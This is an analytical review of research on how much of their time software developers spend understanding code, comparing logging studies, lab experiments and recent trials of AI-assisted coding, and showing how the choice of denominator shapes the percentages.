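Xia and colleagues also looked for the causes of long periods of comprehension. They first asked their ten interviewees what these might be. Two of the researchers then used the logged events and screen snapshots to replay a random sample of 200 sessions in which developers had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. They assigned each session an average of 2.4 causes.

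| Cause | Sessions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Missing or insufficient comments | 92 (46%) |
| Rewriting search queries and looking through results | 83 (42%) |
| Missing, ambiguous or incomplete documents | 79 (40%) |
| Meaningless names | 75 (38%) |
| Very long classes or methods | 63 (32%) |
| Inconsistent coding styles | 42 (21%) |
| Tracing inherited code through several classes | 38 (19%) |
| Searching for the right document | 12 (6%) |
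| Unfamiliarity with the business logic | 0 |

In one example, a method opened five files and called the objects that read them br1 to br5, so a developer kept going back to the top to check which was which. In another, a developer looking for a bug spent half an hour on a class of more than 2,000 lines that handled several kinds of stock trading.

The researchers call these root causes, but they did not examine any short sessions for comparison, so their data can't establish causes. If nearly half the code in these projects lacks adequate comments, missing comments will turn up in nearly half of the short sessions too. Better evidence that missing comments slow developers down is that in 30 of the 200 sessions, the developer added the comments after eventually understanding the code.

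The zero in the last row is also misleading. Business logic means the rules of the activity the software supports, such as how a bank transfers money between funds. Five of the ten interviewees said that not knowing it made programs hard to understand, and one said this was very common among people new to a project. The researchers probably found no examples because they could see in a replay that a comment was missing, but not what the developer didn't know. In one session, a developer spent more than two hours on a requirements document whose rules for transferring funds were too short and unclear. The researchers attributed this to the document, but someone who already knew how such transfers work might have needed only a few minutes.

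### Replications and comparable studies

As of late 2026, no one seems to have replicated either study in the field. Researchers have logged developers at work in several other studies, but those mostly measure something else.

The closest in method is an earlier paper by the team behind the Pharo study. Minelli, Mocci and colleagues, in *Quantifying Program Comprehension with Interaction Data*, analysed the work of seven Smalltalk developers and 15 master's students who were programming in Java. Their logs recorded that a developer had edited something, but not the individual keystrokes, so they had to assume how much of the time before each edit the developer had spent on it. They tried values from 10% to 90%, made similar assumptions about the time spent inspecting running programs, and counted what was left, apart from half a second for each navigation step, as understanding. The result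 was 54% to 88% for the Smalltalk developers and 56% to 94% for the students. The middle assumptions give 71% and 75%, but a method that assigns all the leftover time to understanding was always likely to find a lot of it. (These logs come to about 240 hours, so they are not the source of the mistaken 700 either.)

The most useful comparison for the Chinese study is *Patterns of developers behaviour* (Astromskis, Bavota and colleagues, 2017). It covers 1,008 hours of logged work by six professional developers on three C++ systems at a company that makes real-time software for controlling machines in manufacturing and agriculture. The logging tool recorded every program on the computer, whereas ActivitySpace logs only those on a chosen list. In an average session, the developers spent 61% of the time with source code files, 16% on utilities such as image processing tools, 14% communicating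 with other developers, 8% running the system they were developing and 2% looking for help online.

The tool could not distinguish reading code from writing it, so the 61% does not measure comprehension alone. The result does suggest that the browser figure from the Chinese firms depends heavily on the kind of work. Astromskis and colleagues' 2% counts only searches for help and question-and-answer sites, while the 27% from the Chinese firms also covers email, internal systems and more. But searching for solutions made up 43% of the sampled pages at those firms, or about 12% of working time if pages again stand in for minutes, which is still several times the 2%. Developers who write C++ for specialised machines may find less help on the web than people who build web applications in Java. The C++ developers also spent far more of their time in the code itself, so it would be a mistake to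 treat 20% as a constant for comprehension in the development environment.

Two other studies borrow part of the approach. Singh and Pollock (2016), in *A Case Study of Program Comprehension Effort and Technical Debt Estimations*, used 69 hours of logs from one industrial application to look for links between comprehension effort and signs of poor design in the code. *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension* (2023) used the pause rule from the Pharo study, with an idle threshold of ten minutes, in an experiment. Participants who viewed code on a canvas spent less time on understanding and navigation than the control group. This shows that other researchers find the rule usable, but the experiment can't test the rule because it assumes the rule is valid.

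In *A Study of Visual Studio Usage in Practice*, Amann, Proksch and colleagues logged how developers use the different parts of Visual Studio. According to *Evolving with AI*, they found that developers interact with it for only 25% of their time. This at least agrees with the Chinese data that much of the work happens outside the development environment.

All of these logs date from before AI coding assistants were widely used. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a small study closer to present conditions, observed ten developers using a coding agent on one codebase in a timed session and recorded how long they spent monitoring the agent and viewing code. The researchers caution that monitoring time may overstate how much attention the developers paid, and that viewing time may understate how much they read.

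## How the figure changes with the hours it is divided by

In a laboratory experiment, ten programmers spent an average of 25 minutes of a 70-minute session looking at code that was irrelevant to their task. *Eliciting Design Requirements for Maintenance-Oriented IDEs* (Ko, Aung and Myers, 2005) reports this as 46% of their time. *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* (Ko, Myers and colleagues, 2006), a longer account of the same experiment, reports it as about 36%. The 25 minutes, which are the same in both papers, are 36% of the whole session and 46% of the 55 minutes left after subtracting the interruptions the researchers built in.

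Studies of comprehension differ by much more than this, because researchers have divided comprehension time by time on a set task, time in the development environment, active time at the computer, or the whole working day. An hour of reading is a much smaller share of a working day than of a task session, because the day also includes email, meetings and coffee breaks.

### Time on a set task

Ko and colleagues recruited 31 people and analysed the ten with the most Java experience, all of them students. They worked on a 503-line drawing program that they had never seen and that had no comments or documentation. Three of the five tasks were to fix faults, such as a colour control that could not produce yellow, and two were to add features, such as a tool for drawing straight lines. The programmers earned $10 for each correct solution. Alerts simulated requests from coworkers by appearing about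 every three minutes and requiring the programmer to multiply two two-digit numbers. The alerts took up 22% of the session.

Two of the researchers went through the screen recordings and noted when each action started and stopped. They divide the time outside the interruptions roughly as follows:

| Activity | Share of task time |
|---|---|
| Searching for text and following links between parts of the code | 25% |
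| Reading code | 20% |
| Editing code | 20% |
| Testing the program | 10% |
| Reading documentation for Java's libraries | 6% |
| Switching between applications | 5% |

The remaining 14% or so includes reading the task descriptions.

The 35% that later papers quote comes from a calculation separate from this breakdown. Ko and colleagues added up the time that programmers spent on the mechanics of getting from one piece of code to another, which came to 19 of the 55 minutes, or 35%. Programmers spent about 10 of those 19 minutes scrolling through files to find a particular place, and 5 finding the right file among the tabs and the file list. They spent the rest on things like stepping through search results and going back to code they had just left.

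So Minelli and colleagues are right that the 35% is navigation, and Xia and colleagues are wrong to call it understanding. The mistake is easy to make from the abstract of the 2005 paper, which mentions evidence that programmers spend most of their time understanding code and, a few sentences later, suggests that better tools could save up to 35% of maintenance time.

(The 35% is also larger than the 25% for searching and following links, so some of those 19 minutes must be in other rows of the table. Much of the scrolling is probably under reading, which was generally the researchers' default label when they saw no other action.)

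The share of time spent on comprehension in the experiment depends on which activities are counted. Reading code and documentation took 26% of the time. Adding searching and following links brings the share to 51%, close to the old estimate of one half. Adding testing, which can show how a program behaves as well as whether a change works, brings it to 61%.

Editing took about 20% of the time, compared with 5% in both of the main logging studies. The time limit and the payments may explain part of the difference. The observers also probably counted hesitations during an edit as editing, whereas the logging tools count any hesitation of more than a second as comprehension.

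### Time in the development environment

*When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2015) is a much larger study than the Pharo one, and its figure for reading is close to the Pharo study's 70%. It used data from 416 developers, collected through WatchDog, an add-on for Eclipse. The developers had Eclipse open for 24,255 hours over about four months. WatchDog labels the time in each Java file as reading or typing, and stops counting when the developer has been inactive for too long.

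Developers spent 67% of their time in production code (the code that does the program's actual work) reading it. For test code, which checks that the production code works, reading took 77%. They spent three quarters of their time in production code and one quarter in tests, so reading took

0.75 × 67% + 0.25 × 77% = 69.5%

of the time in Java files.

This match with the 70% is mostly a coincidence. The denominator leaves out everything developers did in Eclipse outside Java files. The remaining time also breaks down differently, with WatchDog recording typing for about 30% of the time and DFlow recording editing for 5%. WatchDog presumably treats short pauses between keystrokes as part of typing. If DFlow did the same, its comprehension share would be lower.

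Beller and colleagues also asked developers to estimate how they divided their time between production code and tests. On average, the developers estimated that they spent 48% of it on tests, but the logged figure was 25%. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) extended the data to 2,443 developers, four development environments and two and a half years. The estimate was then about 50% and the logged figure 28%. The follow-up builds on the earlier data, so it is not an independent replication, and the Visual Studio users in its sample supplied no estimates.

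Some of the gap could come from the denominator. WatchDog can't detect someone testing a program by hand or planning tests on a whiteboard, and the developers may have included both in their estimates. They also gave those estimates when they registered a project, so for new projects they were partly forecasting. But the denominator can't explain why, in the 2015 data, nobody using WatchDog opened or ran a test during the study in 53% of the projects whose developers said they had tests written with JUnit, a standard Java testing tool.

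The IBM survey behind the old estimate of one half most likely also relied on developers' estimates of their own time. If developers can misjudge their testing time by a factor of two, even though tests have their own files, they can easily misjudge their comprehension time as badly. They may overstate testing because they feel they ought to do more of it, but few people feel that way about working out what old code does, so it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate comprehension.

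### Active time at the computer

Xia and colleagues' 58% is a share of active time at the computer, but they count any pause of up to an hour as active. Astromskis and colleagues use a similar denominator for their 1,008 hours of logs from six C++ developers. They count a gap of up to 14 minutes as part of a working session, and measure each activity from one logged event to the next. If a developer opens a file and then spends 12 minutes getting coffee, those 12 minutes count as time on code. The researchers accepted this to avoid losing long periods of reading.

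They tried every limit from 1 to 120 minutes and counted the resulting sessions. They chose 14 minutes because it was the shortest limit that could be moved by one minute without changing the number of sessions by more than 5%. This makes the number of sessions stable, but it isn't evidence that developers are working during a 13-minute gap.

The 61% that these developers spent with source code files is an average over sessions, so a five-minute session counts as much as a five-hour one. It is possible to recover the actual hours by multiplying the number of activities of each type by their average length:

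| Activity | Average share of a session | Hours | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code files | 61% | 664 | 66% |
| Utilities | 16% | 124 | 12% |
| Communicating with other developers | 14% | 119 | 12% |
| Running the system | 8% | 91 | 9% |
| Looking for help online | 2% | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| Unrelated programs | 1% | 7 | 0.7% |

The total comes to 1,008 hours, as expected. Changing the method of averaging makes little difference to the figure for code, but reduces the figure for online help from 2% to 0.2%. A few short sessions with a lot of searching must account for most of the 2%.

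The 66% includes both reading and writing. If these developers read for 70% of their time in code files, as the WatchDog users did, they spent about 46% of their active time reading code. That is a rough figure for a different language and different people, but it is more than twice the 20% that Xia and colleagues measured for comprehension in the development environment.

Some of the time spent running the system probably also went into comprehension. Developers often ran it straight after working on a code file, and Astromskis and colleagues think they did so partly to understand the code. All 1,038 sessions include some work on code files, so the total contains no sessions spent entirely on email or documents, which slightly raises code's share.

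### The whole working day

In *The Work Life of Developers* (2018), Meyer, Barton and colleagues monitored 20 professional developers at four companies in the United States, Canada and Switzerland for an average of 11 working days each. Their software recorded the active program every ten seconds. It also prompted the developers about once an hour to report what they had been doing, which let the researchers identify some of the meetings and breaks.

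On an average day, 8.4 hours passed between a developer's first and last use of the keyboard or mouse. The developer was active at the computer for only 4.3 of them, where "active" excludes any gap of two minutes or more. The researchers divide the day as follows:

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Coding (reading, editing and navigating code) | 21.0% |
| Email | 14.5% |
| Remote desktop, activity unknown | 12.0% |
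| Work-related web browsing | 11.4% |
| Other, including breaks | 11.4% |
| Reading and writing documents | 6.6% |
| Planned meetings | 6.5% |
| Unrelated web browsing | 5.9% |
| Planning | 4.8% |
| Informal meetings | 3.4% |
| Code review | 1.3% |
| Version control (recording and merging changes) | 0.7% |
| Using the debugger | 0.4% |

Most of the code reading is in the first row, mixed with writing and navigation. Some is under code review, version control and the debugger, and an unknown amount is under remote desktop, which developers use to operate another computer. Even if all of these were entirely reading, they would total only 35%.

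A lot of reading may also be missing from the table altogether, because the software recorded a developer as idle after ten seconds without any input. When the developer hadn't reported a meeting or a break, the researchers could not tell what the idle time was for, so they left it out of the total. The denominator is therefore not quite the whole day.

In an average hour, developers stopped using the computer 2.5 times, for about four minutes each time. Meyer and colleagues treat these ten minutes or so as short breaks and attribute them mainly to coffee and questions from coworkers, though they add that developers may also have been reading or thinking. Both main logging studies would count a four-minute pause at the computer as comprehension. This difference alone could mean that a lot of the time counted as breaks in one study would count as comprehension in another.

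Direct observation avoids this problem, at least in principle. In *Collaboration, Information Seeking and Communication* (2011), Gonçalves, de Souza and González report on 14 developers at a large software organisation in Brazil. One of the researchers observed them for about 51 hours, using a watch and a notepad to record each activity, the tools they used and the people they talked to.

The developers spent 45% of their time collaborating, 40% working alone, and 15% on breaks and other things. They spent 33% of their time alone in development environments and database tools, which is only 13% of the day and includes both reading and writing code. They spent slightly longer in word processors.

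The researchers also counted time by purpose and found that developers spent 32% of the day looking for information. This overlaps with the other categories, since a developer can look for information alone or by asking someone. Questions about the implementation and the business rules took up about 40% of that time, or 13% of the day. Much of this was presumably conversation, because three quarters of the collaboration was face to face.

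A computer log can't record a developer learning from a colleague at the next desk. But if the conversation lasts less than five minutes, the pause rule counts it as comprehension, which happens to be correct here.

### Converting the 58% to a working fortnight

Xia and colleagues give enough information to convert their figure from logged time to working time. The logging covered ten working days, or 80 hours at eight hours a day:

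- The log has 3,148 hours for 78 developers, or 40.4 hours each.
- Comprehension took 57.6% of that, which is 23.3 hours, or 29% of the fortnight.
- Comprehension in the development environment took 19.95% of the logged time, which is 8.1 hours, or 10% of the fortnight.

Including all the navigation that could have taken place in the development environment raises the 10% to 22%.

The calculation assumes that everyone worked 80 hours. If they worked 90, the share spent on comprehension falls from 29% to 26%. It also assumes that the log covers all ten days for everyone. If some people were on leave or did not run the tool every day, the log covers fewer than 80 of their working hours, and the true share is higher.

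The biggest assumption is that developers learned nothing about their programs during the 40 hours that the tool did not log. These hours include long meetings and any work on the command line. If developers spent a fifth of them finding out how the system works, comprehension rises from 29% to 39% of the fortnight. The Brazilian observations suggest that developers do spend some of such hours this way. The 29% could also be too high, because it counts every pause of up to five minutes as comprehension.

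The data from Meyer and colleagues provide a check on the 40 hours. Their developers were active for 4.3 of 8.4 hours, or 51% of the day, and the Chinese developers logged 40.4 of 80 hours, also 51%. The match is a little suspicious because Xia and colleagues include much longer gaps in their total, so the Chinese figure should be clearly higher if the two groups worked in similar ways. Either the Chinese developers spent more time away from their computers, or the log is missing some of their work. If it is missing work, 29% is probably too low.

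The Pharo study's figure can't be converted in the same way, because nobody recorded how much of the participants' working week the sessions covered. A rough estimate can instead use Meyer and colleagues' study, in which developers spent 11.3% of their computer time in Visual Studio and Eclipse; 70% of that is 8%. This is close to the 10% above, but some of those developers did much of their programming through a remote connection, so 8% is best read as a minimum for that group.

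The table below is ordered roughly from the narrowest denominator to the widest. The later works that quote the IBM survey do not give the number of respondents.

| Study | What counts | Divided by | People | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fjeldstad and Hamlen | Studying code, documents and the request | Time on maintenance tasks | Unknown | 47% (enhancements), 62% (corrections) |
| Ko and colleagues | Reading code | Task time without interruptions | 10 | About 20% |
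| Ko and colleagues | Mechanics of navigation | Task time without interruptions | 10 | 35% |
| Beller and colleagues | Reading Java files | Time in Java files | 416 | About 70% |
| Minelli and colleagues | Pauses, mouse drifting, examining running programs | Sessions in the development environment | 18 | 70% |
| Astromskis and colleagues | Reading and writing code files | Computer sessions that include code | 6 | 61% of an average session, 66% of hours |
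| Xia and colleagues | Comprehension in all programs | Logged working time | 78 | 58% |
| Xia and colleagues | Comprehension in the development environment | Logged working time | 78 | 20% |
| Meyer and colleagues | Reading, editing and navigating code | Working day without unexplained idle time | 20 | 21% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | Working alone in development and database tools | Observed working day, including breaks | 14 | 13% |
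| Xia and colleagues, converted | Comprehension in all programs | Nominal 80-hour fortnight | 78 | 29% |
| Xia and colleagues, converted | Comprehension in the development environment | Nominal 80-hour fortnight | 78 | 10% |

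## How experience, project phase and unfamiliar code change comprehension time

Developers at the two Chinese firms varied widely around the 58% average. Those with less than three years of professional experience spent 66% of their logged time on comprehension, while those with more than five years spent 44%. The share was also higher on projects in maintenance than on projects still in development. But these comparisons are based on years in the profession or on whole projects, so they don't show how long a developer of any experience level takes to understand a program they are opening for the first time. The evidence on that comes from smaller studies, the most useful of which measured time in minutes.

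### Years of experience

Xia and colleagues divided their participants into three groups:

| Professional experience | Comprehension share |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 years | 66.37% |
| 3 to 5 years | 55.97% |
| More than 5 years | 44.43% |

The paper's analysis of variance implies that experience accounts for 68% of the variation between developers in the share of time they spend on comprehension, compared with 24% for project phase and 20% for programming language. Most of the difference between the three experience groups arises in the development environment. The groups did not differ significantly in how much comprehension they did in web browsers or document editors.

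Experienced developers may spend a smaller share of their time on comprehension because they understand code faster, because they spend more of their day on other things, or both. The paper does not break down the remaining time by experience, and that time includes breaks and conversations lasting five minutes to an hour. A senior developer who often stops to answer colleagues' questions would have a lower share even if they read code no faster than anyone else.

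A third explanation, suggested by the interviews, is that experienced developers at these firms had seen similar programs before. The firms tend to keep people in one field, and one interviewee had worked on five financial systems. Another, with more than seven years and 20 projects of experience, could often predict from a requirements document how the code would look. The same person expected to need a lot of time on an unfamiliar kind of project, such as one written in Matlab.

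All ten interviewees agreed that senior developers tend to spend less time on comprehension, but two disagreed when the researchers later sent them the results. One of them, the developer with 20 projects, now found the result surprising because senior developers do code reviews and architecture design, which "require them to understand source code and the implementation of systems more".

Both remarks can be true. Experience probably reduces the comprehension a given task needs, while seniority brings tasks that need more of it. The 44% combines both effects across whatever work the senior developers did in those two weeks. It isn't a reliable estimate for a senior developer who is reviewing, because the study did not measure reviewing separately.

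### Maintenance, language and outside libraries

Developers spent 63.22% of their time on comprehension in the three maintenance projects and 53.54% in the four new-development projects. The paper reports the same two figures for Java and C#, although grouping the projects by language only partly matches grouping them by phase.

One of the pairs is therefore probably an error, and the paper's statistics suggest it is the pair for the languages. They imply a gap of about 9.7 points between the phases and 8.7 points between the languages, and the printed figures are 9.7 points apart. Weighting each project's average by its number of participants gives about 62% for Java and 54% for C#, so the error makes little practical difference.

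It is a bigger problem that the effect of phase is as hard to isolate as that of language, because the two largely coincide. The same weighting gives these averages:

| | Java | C# |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 63.6% (28 developers) | 55.8% (4 developers) |
| New development | 56.4% (9 developers) | 53.7% (38 developers) |

The result could be due to maintenance, Java, or something particular to the two Java projects in maintenance. The significance tests don't help much, because they treat each developer as an independent observation, while phase and language vary only from project to project, and there are only seven projects.

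Interviewees gave three reasons why maintenance should require more comprehension than new development. First, people leave and their replacements have to learn the code. One interviewee said that half the team sometimes leaves. Second, developers on new projects spend more time on requirements and less on code. In the logs, comprehension in document editors took 14% of working time in new development and 6% in maintenance, which is consistent with this reason. Third, programs in maintenance are larger, but the largest of the seven, with 11 million lines, had the lowest share of time spent on comprehension, at 52%. Size may still affect how many hours comprehension takes. In *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of a tool that shows novices where experts looked in the code, participants said the time they would need for an entirely new codebase depended largely on its size.

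The number of outside libraries (code that a project takes from elsewhere) has the strongest relationship with the comprehension share. The rank correlation is 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. They do match exactly within each language:

| Language | Outside libraries | Comprehension share |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 2 | 51.8% |
| C# | 4 | 55.8% |
| C# | 6 | 56.2% |
| Java | 14 | 53.3% |
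| Java | 18 | 58.9% |
| Java | 22 | 63.4% |
| Java | 25 | 64.1% |

This pattern is striking for only seven projects, but the two with the most libraries are again the Java projects in maintenance. The extra comprehension also took place in the development environment rather than the browser, which is a little odd if developers were learning how the libraries work, because library documentation is mostly on the web. A project's age had almost no relationship with the share of time spent on comprehension.

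### Knowing how to program and knowing the program

A developer with one year of experience can thoroughly know a program that a developer with 15 years of experience knows nothing about. Comparing groups by years in the profession mixes general experience with knowledge of the particular program, because people who have been at a firm longer have usually had more time to learn its code.

The newcomer with 96 logged hours, whom Xia and colleagues left out of their averages, could have helped to separate these factors. Including this person would have raised the overall figure by less than half a percentage point, even if they had spent 90% of their time on comprehension. The paper doesn't report their share, but at the average of 58% they would have spent 55 hours on comprehension, compared with 23 for a typical participant. Their share could well have been higher, since two senior interviewees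 said that developers spend more than 90% of their time on comprehension when they re-engineer old systems that lack documentation.

A small comparison in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a better idea of how much familiarity with the code affects the time a task takes. The researchers timed maintainers of one of their own code repositories, and outside contractors who had not worked on it, on real tasks from that repository. On the four tasks with times for both groups, maintainers took between 5 and 20 minutes and contractors took between 69 and 113, which made the contractors about 5 to 19 times slower, depending on the task.

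One task was to write simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. On another task, a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

Four tasks is a small sample, and unfamiliar code was not the only obstacle. Some contractors did not know the project's tools or had to review a statistical method. The maintainers may also have had a good idea of the solution before timing began. Even if we discount half of the contractors' time for these reasons, they were still at least two and a half times slower than the maintainers.

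The gap was smaller for judging a finished solution, which took contractors 8 minutes on average and maintainers 3.5. But the contractors' scores were much less consistent, with correlations of 50 to 60%, compared with 88 to 91% for the maintainers. The contractors may have been relatively quick partly because they stopped before understanding the change as well as a maintainer would.

*Comprehending Test Code* (2019) found that developers who already knew a project needed less total time to read its tests. Experience with the programming language instead affected the share of time they spent on the parts of a test that set it up and the parts that check the result.

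Experienced people also need time to learn the code at a new workplace. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2015) studied eight product groups at Microsoft and reports that new hires often need weeks or months to become as productive as existing employees. The new hires included professionals with several years of experience. Not all of this delay is comprehension, because new hires also have to get access to systems and learn the company's procedures. But 267 of the 405 people who answered a question about documentation said that a lack of project documentation delayed their first contribution. The study also counts people who transferred from another Microsoft team as existing employees. Some of them will have been new to the code too, so the comparison group was probably slower than people who know it well.

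In *Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency*, Ribeiro, Alves and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 developers at various companies twelve times between February and June 2026. All but five were mid-level or senior. The developers reported gaps in technical knowledge less often as they got used to their work, while delays caused by other teams persisted. The researchers calculated every percentage out of all 27 developers, even when some skipped a survey, so problems look rarer in weeks with few answers. But that would affect both kinds of problem, so it can't easily explain why only one declined.

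Familiarity does not remove the need to read. Corritore and Wiedenbeck (2000), in *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, gave 30 professionals a program of about 800 lines that was new to them. The participants had been programming for nearly 12 years on average. They studied the program for half an hour, and made two changes to it a week or so later:

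| | Documentation opened | Files with the main code opened |
|---|---|---|
| Initial study | 75% | 75% |
| First change | 38% | 57% |
| Second change | 15% | 55% |

The first row is high partly because the participants' task was to study the program. By the second change, they hardly used the documentation, but they still opened more than half of the main code files.

### Seventeen students in two unfamiliar programs

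*Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (Wilson, Senin and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed times for people changing unfamiliar code. The participants were 17 graduate students with between nine months and four years of programming experience. They made small changes to jEdit, a text editor with about 100,000 lines of code, and JabRef, a reference manager with about 78,000. One task was to add the time to each message in jEdit's activity log.

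Each student first made a change unaided in one of the programs. The researchers then taught the students a procedure, gave them a tool called JRipples, and had each of them make a change in the other program. In this procedure, the programmer finds the code that handles the concept named in the request, works out what else the change will affect, and only then starts editing. For the second step, the programmer marks a class (a unit of code) as affected, and JRipples lists the classes that interact with it as the next ones to inspect.

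| Average per change | Unaided | With procedure and tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 374 minutes | 127 minutes | −66% |
| Implementation | 280 minutes | 148 minutes | −47% |
| Total | 654 minutes | 276 minutes | −58% |
| Comprehension share | 57% | 46% | −11 points |

The students' logs suggest that, when unaided, they spent much of their time trying to understand code unrelated to the change, as did the programmers in the laboratory study by Ko and colleagues. With the procedure and tool, the students seem to have chosen more carefully what to read.

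It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the procedure and tool, because every student worked unaided first. By the second change, they had already modified one large Java program, and they were in the first semester of a graduate course. Using two very different programs prevented them from reusing what they had learned about the first program's code, but they could still have become better at navigating unfamiliar code in general. Half of the students should have started with the procedure and tool, although they could not have unlearned the procedure before working unaided. A separate group that made both changes unaided would have avoided this problem.

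The times are also approximate. The students worked on their own laptops in their own time and reported how long each part took, and assistants checked the reports against logs from the development environment. Shape of Code (2025) points out that people tend to round the task times they report. In the unaided stage, 11 of the 17 comprehension times are whole hours, but in the second stage only one is. People do tend to report shorter times more precisely, but if students who reported eight hours counted their lunch breaks, the improvement looks larger than it was.

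Individual results varied widely. Six of the 17 students took longer overall with the procedure and tool than without them. Another student, working unaided, reached the 16-hour limit for both comprehension and implementation, then finished the second change in under two hours with the procedure and tool. Without that student, average comprehension time still fell by 62%.

Professionals would probably be faster than these students, and might gain less from a procedure if they already work in a similar way. But METR's contractors needed more than an hour for tasks that took a maintainer five minutes, so students aren't the only ones who are slow in unfamiliar code. Wilson and colleagues did not test anyone who already knew jEdit or JabRef, so we can't tell from their data how much of the 374 minutes came from unfamiliarity.

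### Why a share says little about hours

Comprehension time in the experiment fell by two thirds, but its share fell by only 11 percentage points because implementation also became faster. If implementation had stayed at 280 minutes, the share would have fallen to 31%. If both had fallen by two thirds, the share would not have changed, and someone who saw only the percentages would have concluded that the procedure and tool made no difference.

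Even the 11-point drop depends on the averaging method. It comes from adding up all the students' minutes, which gives the slowest students the most weight. The average of the students' individual shares of time spent on comprehension fell by only 5 points, from 55% to 50%, and the share rose for eight of the 17. One of those eight was the student who reached both time limits, whose comprehension time fell from 16 hours to 90 minutes while its share rose from 50% to 78%.

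When working unaided, three students each spent exactly 50% of their time on comprehension. This was 20 minutes for one, 8 hours for another, and 16 hours for the third.

Wilson and colleagues also calculated the share of time spent on comprehension for each of the 34 changes. The median was 50%, which they regard as a replication of the old estimate of one half. However, individual shares range from 19% to 97%, and a matching share does not imply that maintainers in the 1980s needed a similar number of hours.

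The share of time spent on comprehension can't exceed 100%, so it is least informative when code is very unfamiliar. Suppose a maintainer makes a five-minute fix by spending three minutes understanding the code and two editing it, a share of 60%. If a contractor takes 81 minutes in total, as one of METR's contractors did, and spends the same two minutes editing, the share is 98%. Comprehension time is about 26 times as long, but the share is less than twice as high.

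## How developers' time and understanding change when AI writes the code

The few existing measurements suggest that developers who work with AI spend a smaller share of their time reading source code and more writing prompts, watching the AI work and checking its output. It is harder to say whether they understand less as a result. Two small studies have tested this. In one, students got much more done with AI but understood the program no better. In the other, most of the developers could explain their changes reasonably well, but one passed most of the tests without being able to explain anything.

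### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At Google DeepMind, AI also wrote most of the production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

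These figures are compatible because the first is about who wrote the code and the last is about whether a person was involved at all. A developer who types one sentence of instructions and accepts the result has directed the change without writing any of it.

The 45-fold increase in new code matters more for comprehension than the 90% figure. Someone who spent ten minutes a day rereading their own new code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours a day to reread 45 times as much at the same pace. Engineers at Anthropic must therefore be reading much faster, reading much less of the code, or leaving some of the reading to AI. They are probably an extreme case, since they build the model they are using.

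### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurement of developers' time with AI, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In this randomised trial by METR, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks from large projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

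Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, finds the same 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Comparing the average times gives a slowdown of 34%, partly because the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder.

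The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and kept 84 hours from 74 tasks after discarding unreliable recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a smaller share reading and searching for information. They spent that time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output instead, and there was also more time when nothing happened on the screen.

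Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it, or about six minutes and three minutes of an average 68-minute recording. Six minutes is short given that 75% of the developers said they read every line of code the AI generated. But the tasks were small, and these developers had made an average of 1,500 earlier changes to the project, so they could probably tell quickly whether new code belonged there.

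Developers also have to understand AI output to review it, so the total time they spend on comprehension may not have fallen as much as the time they spend reading and searching. Some of that time moved from understanding existing code to understanding new code. Much of the new code never went into the project, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

AI slowed developers down more on kinds of task they had done before and on tasks they could do without looking much up, so it seems to have helped least with work they already knew well. One developer said Cursor "found a helper test function that I didn't even know existed". Another, who maintained a very specialised part of the code, thought an agent had no chance of doing better there. Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern moderate, and say their results are consistent with AI substantially speeding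 up work in unfamiliar code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

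METR thinks both estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and had trouble saying how long the task had taken.

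In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR has some doubts about the size of these estimates. Its staff gave the lowest ones, perhaps because they remembered how wrong developers had been in the first trial.

So AI had probably begun to save experienced developers time by early 2026, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The models have improved since then. The trials measured time but did not test whether developers understood the changes they made with AI.

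### What telemetry can and cannot separate

*Evolving with AI*, the largest comparison of activity logs, uses two years of data from 800 developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote more code, deleted more of it and switched contexts more often. In a separate survey, 62 developers noticed little change except in their productivity. The study covers productivity, code quality, editing, reuse and context switching, but not reading time, so it can't show whether developers spent more or less time understanding code. The extra deletion is ambiguous too, since developers may delete code because they checked it carefully or because they accepted it too quickly.

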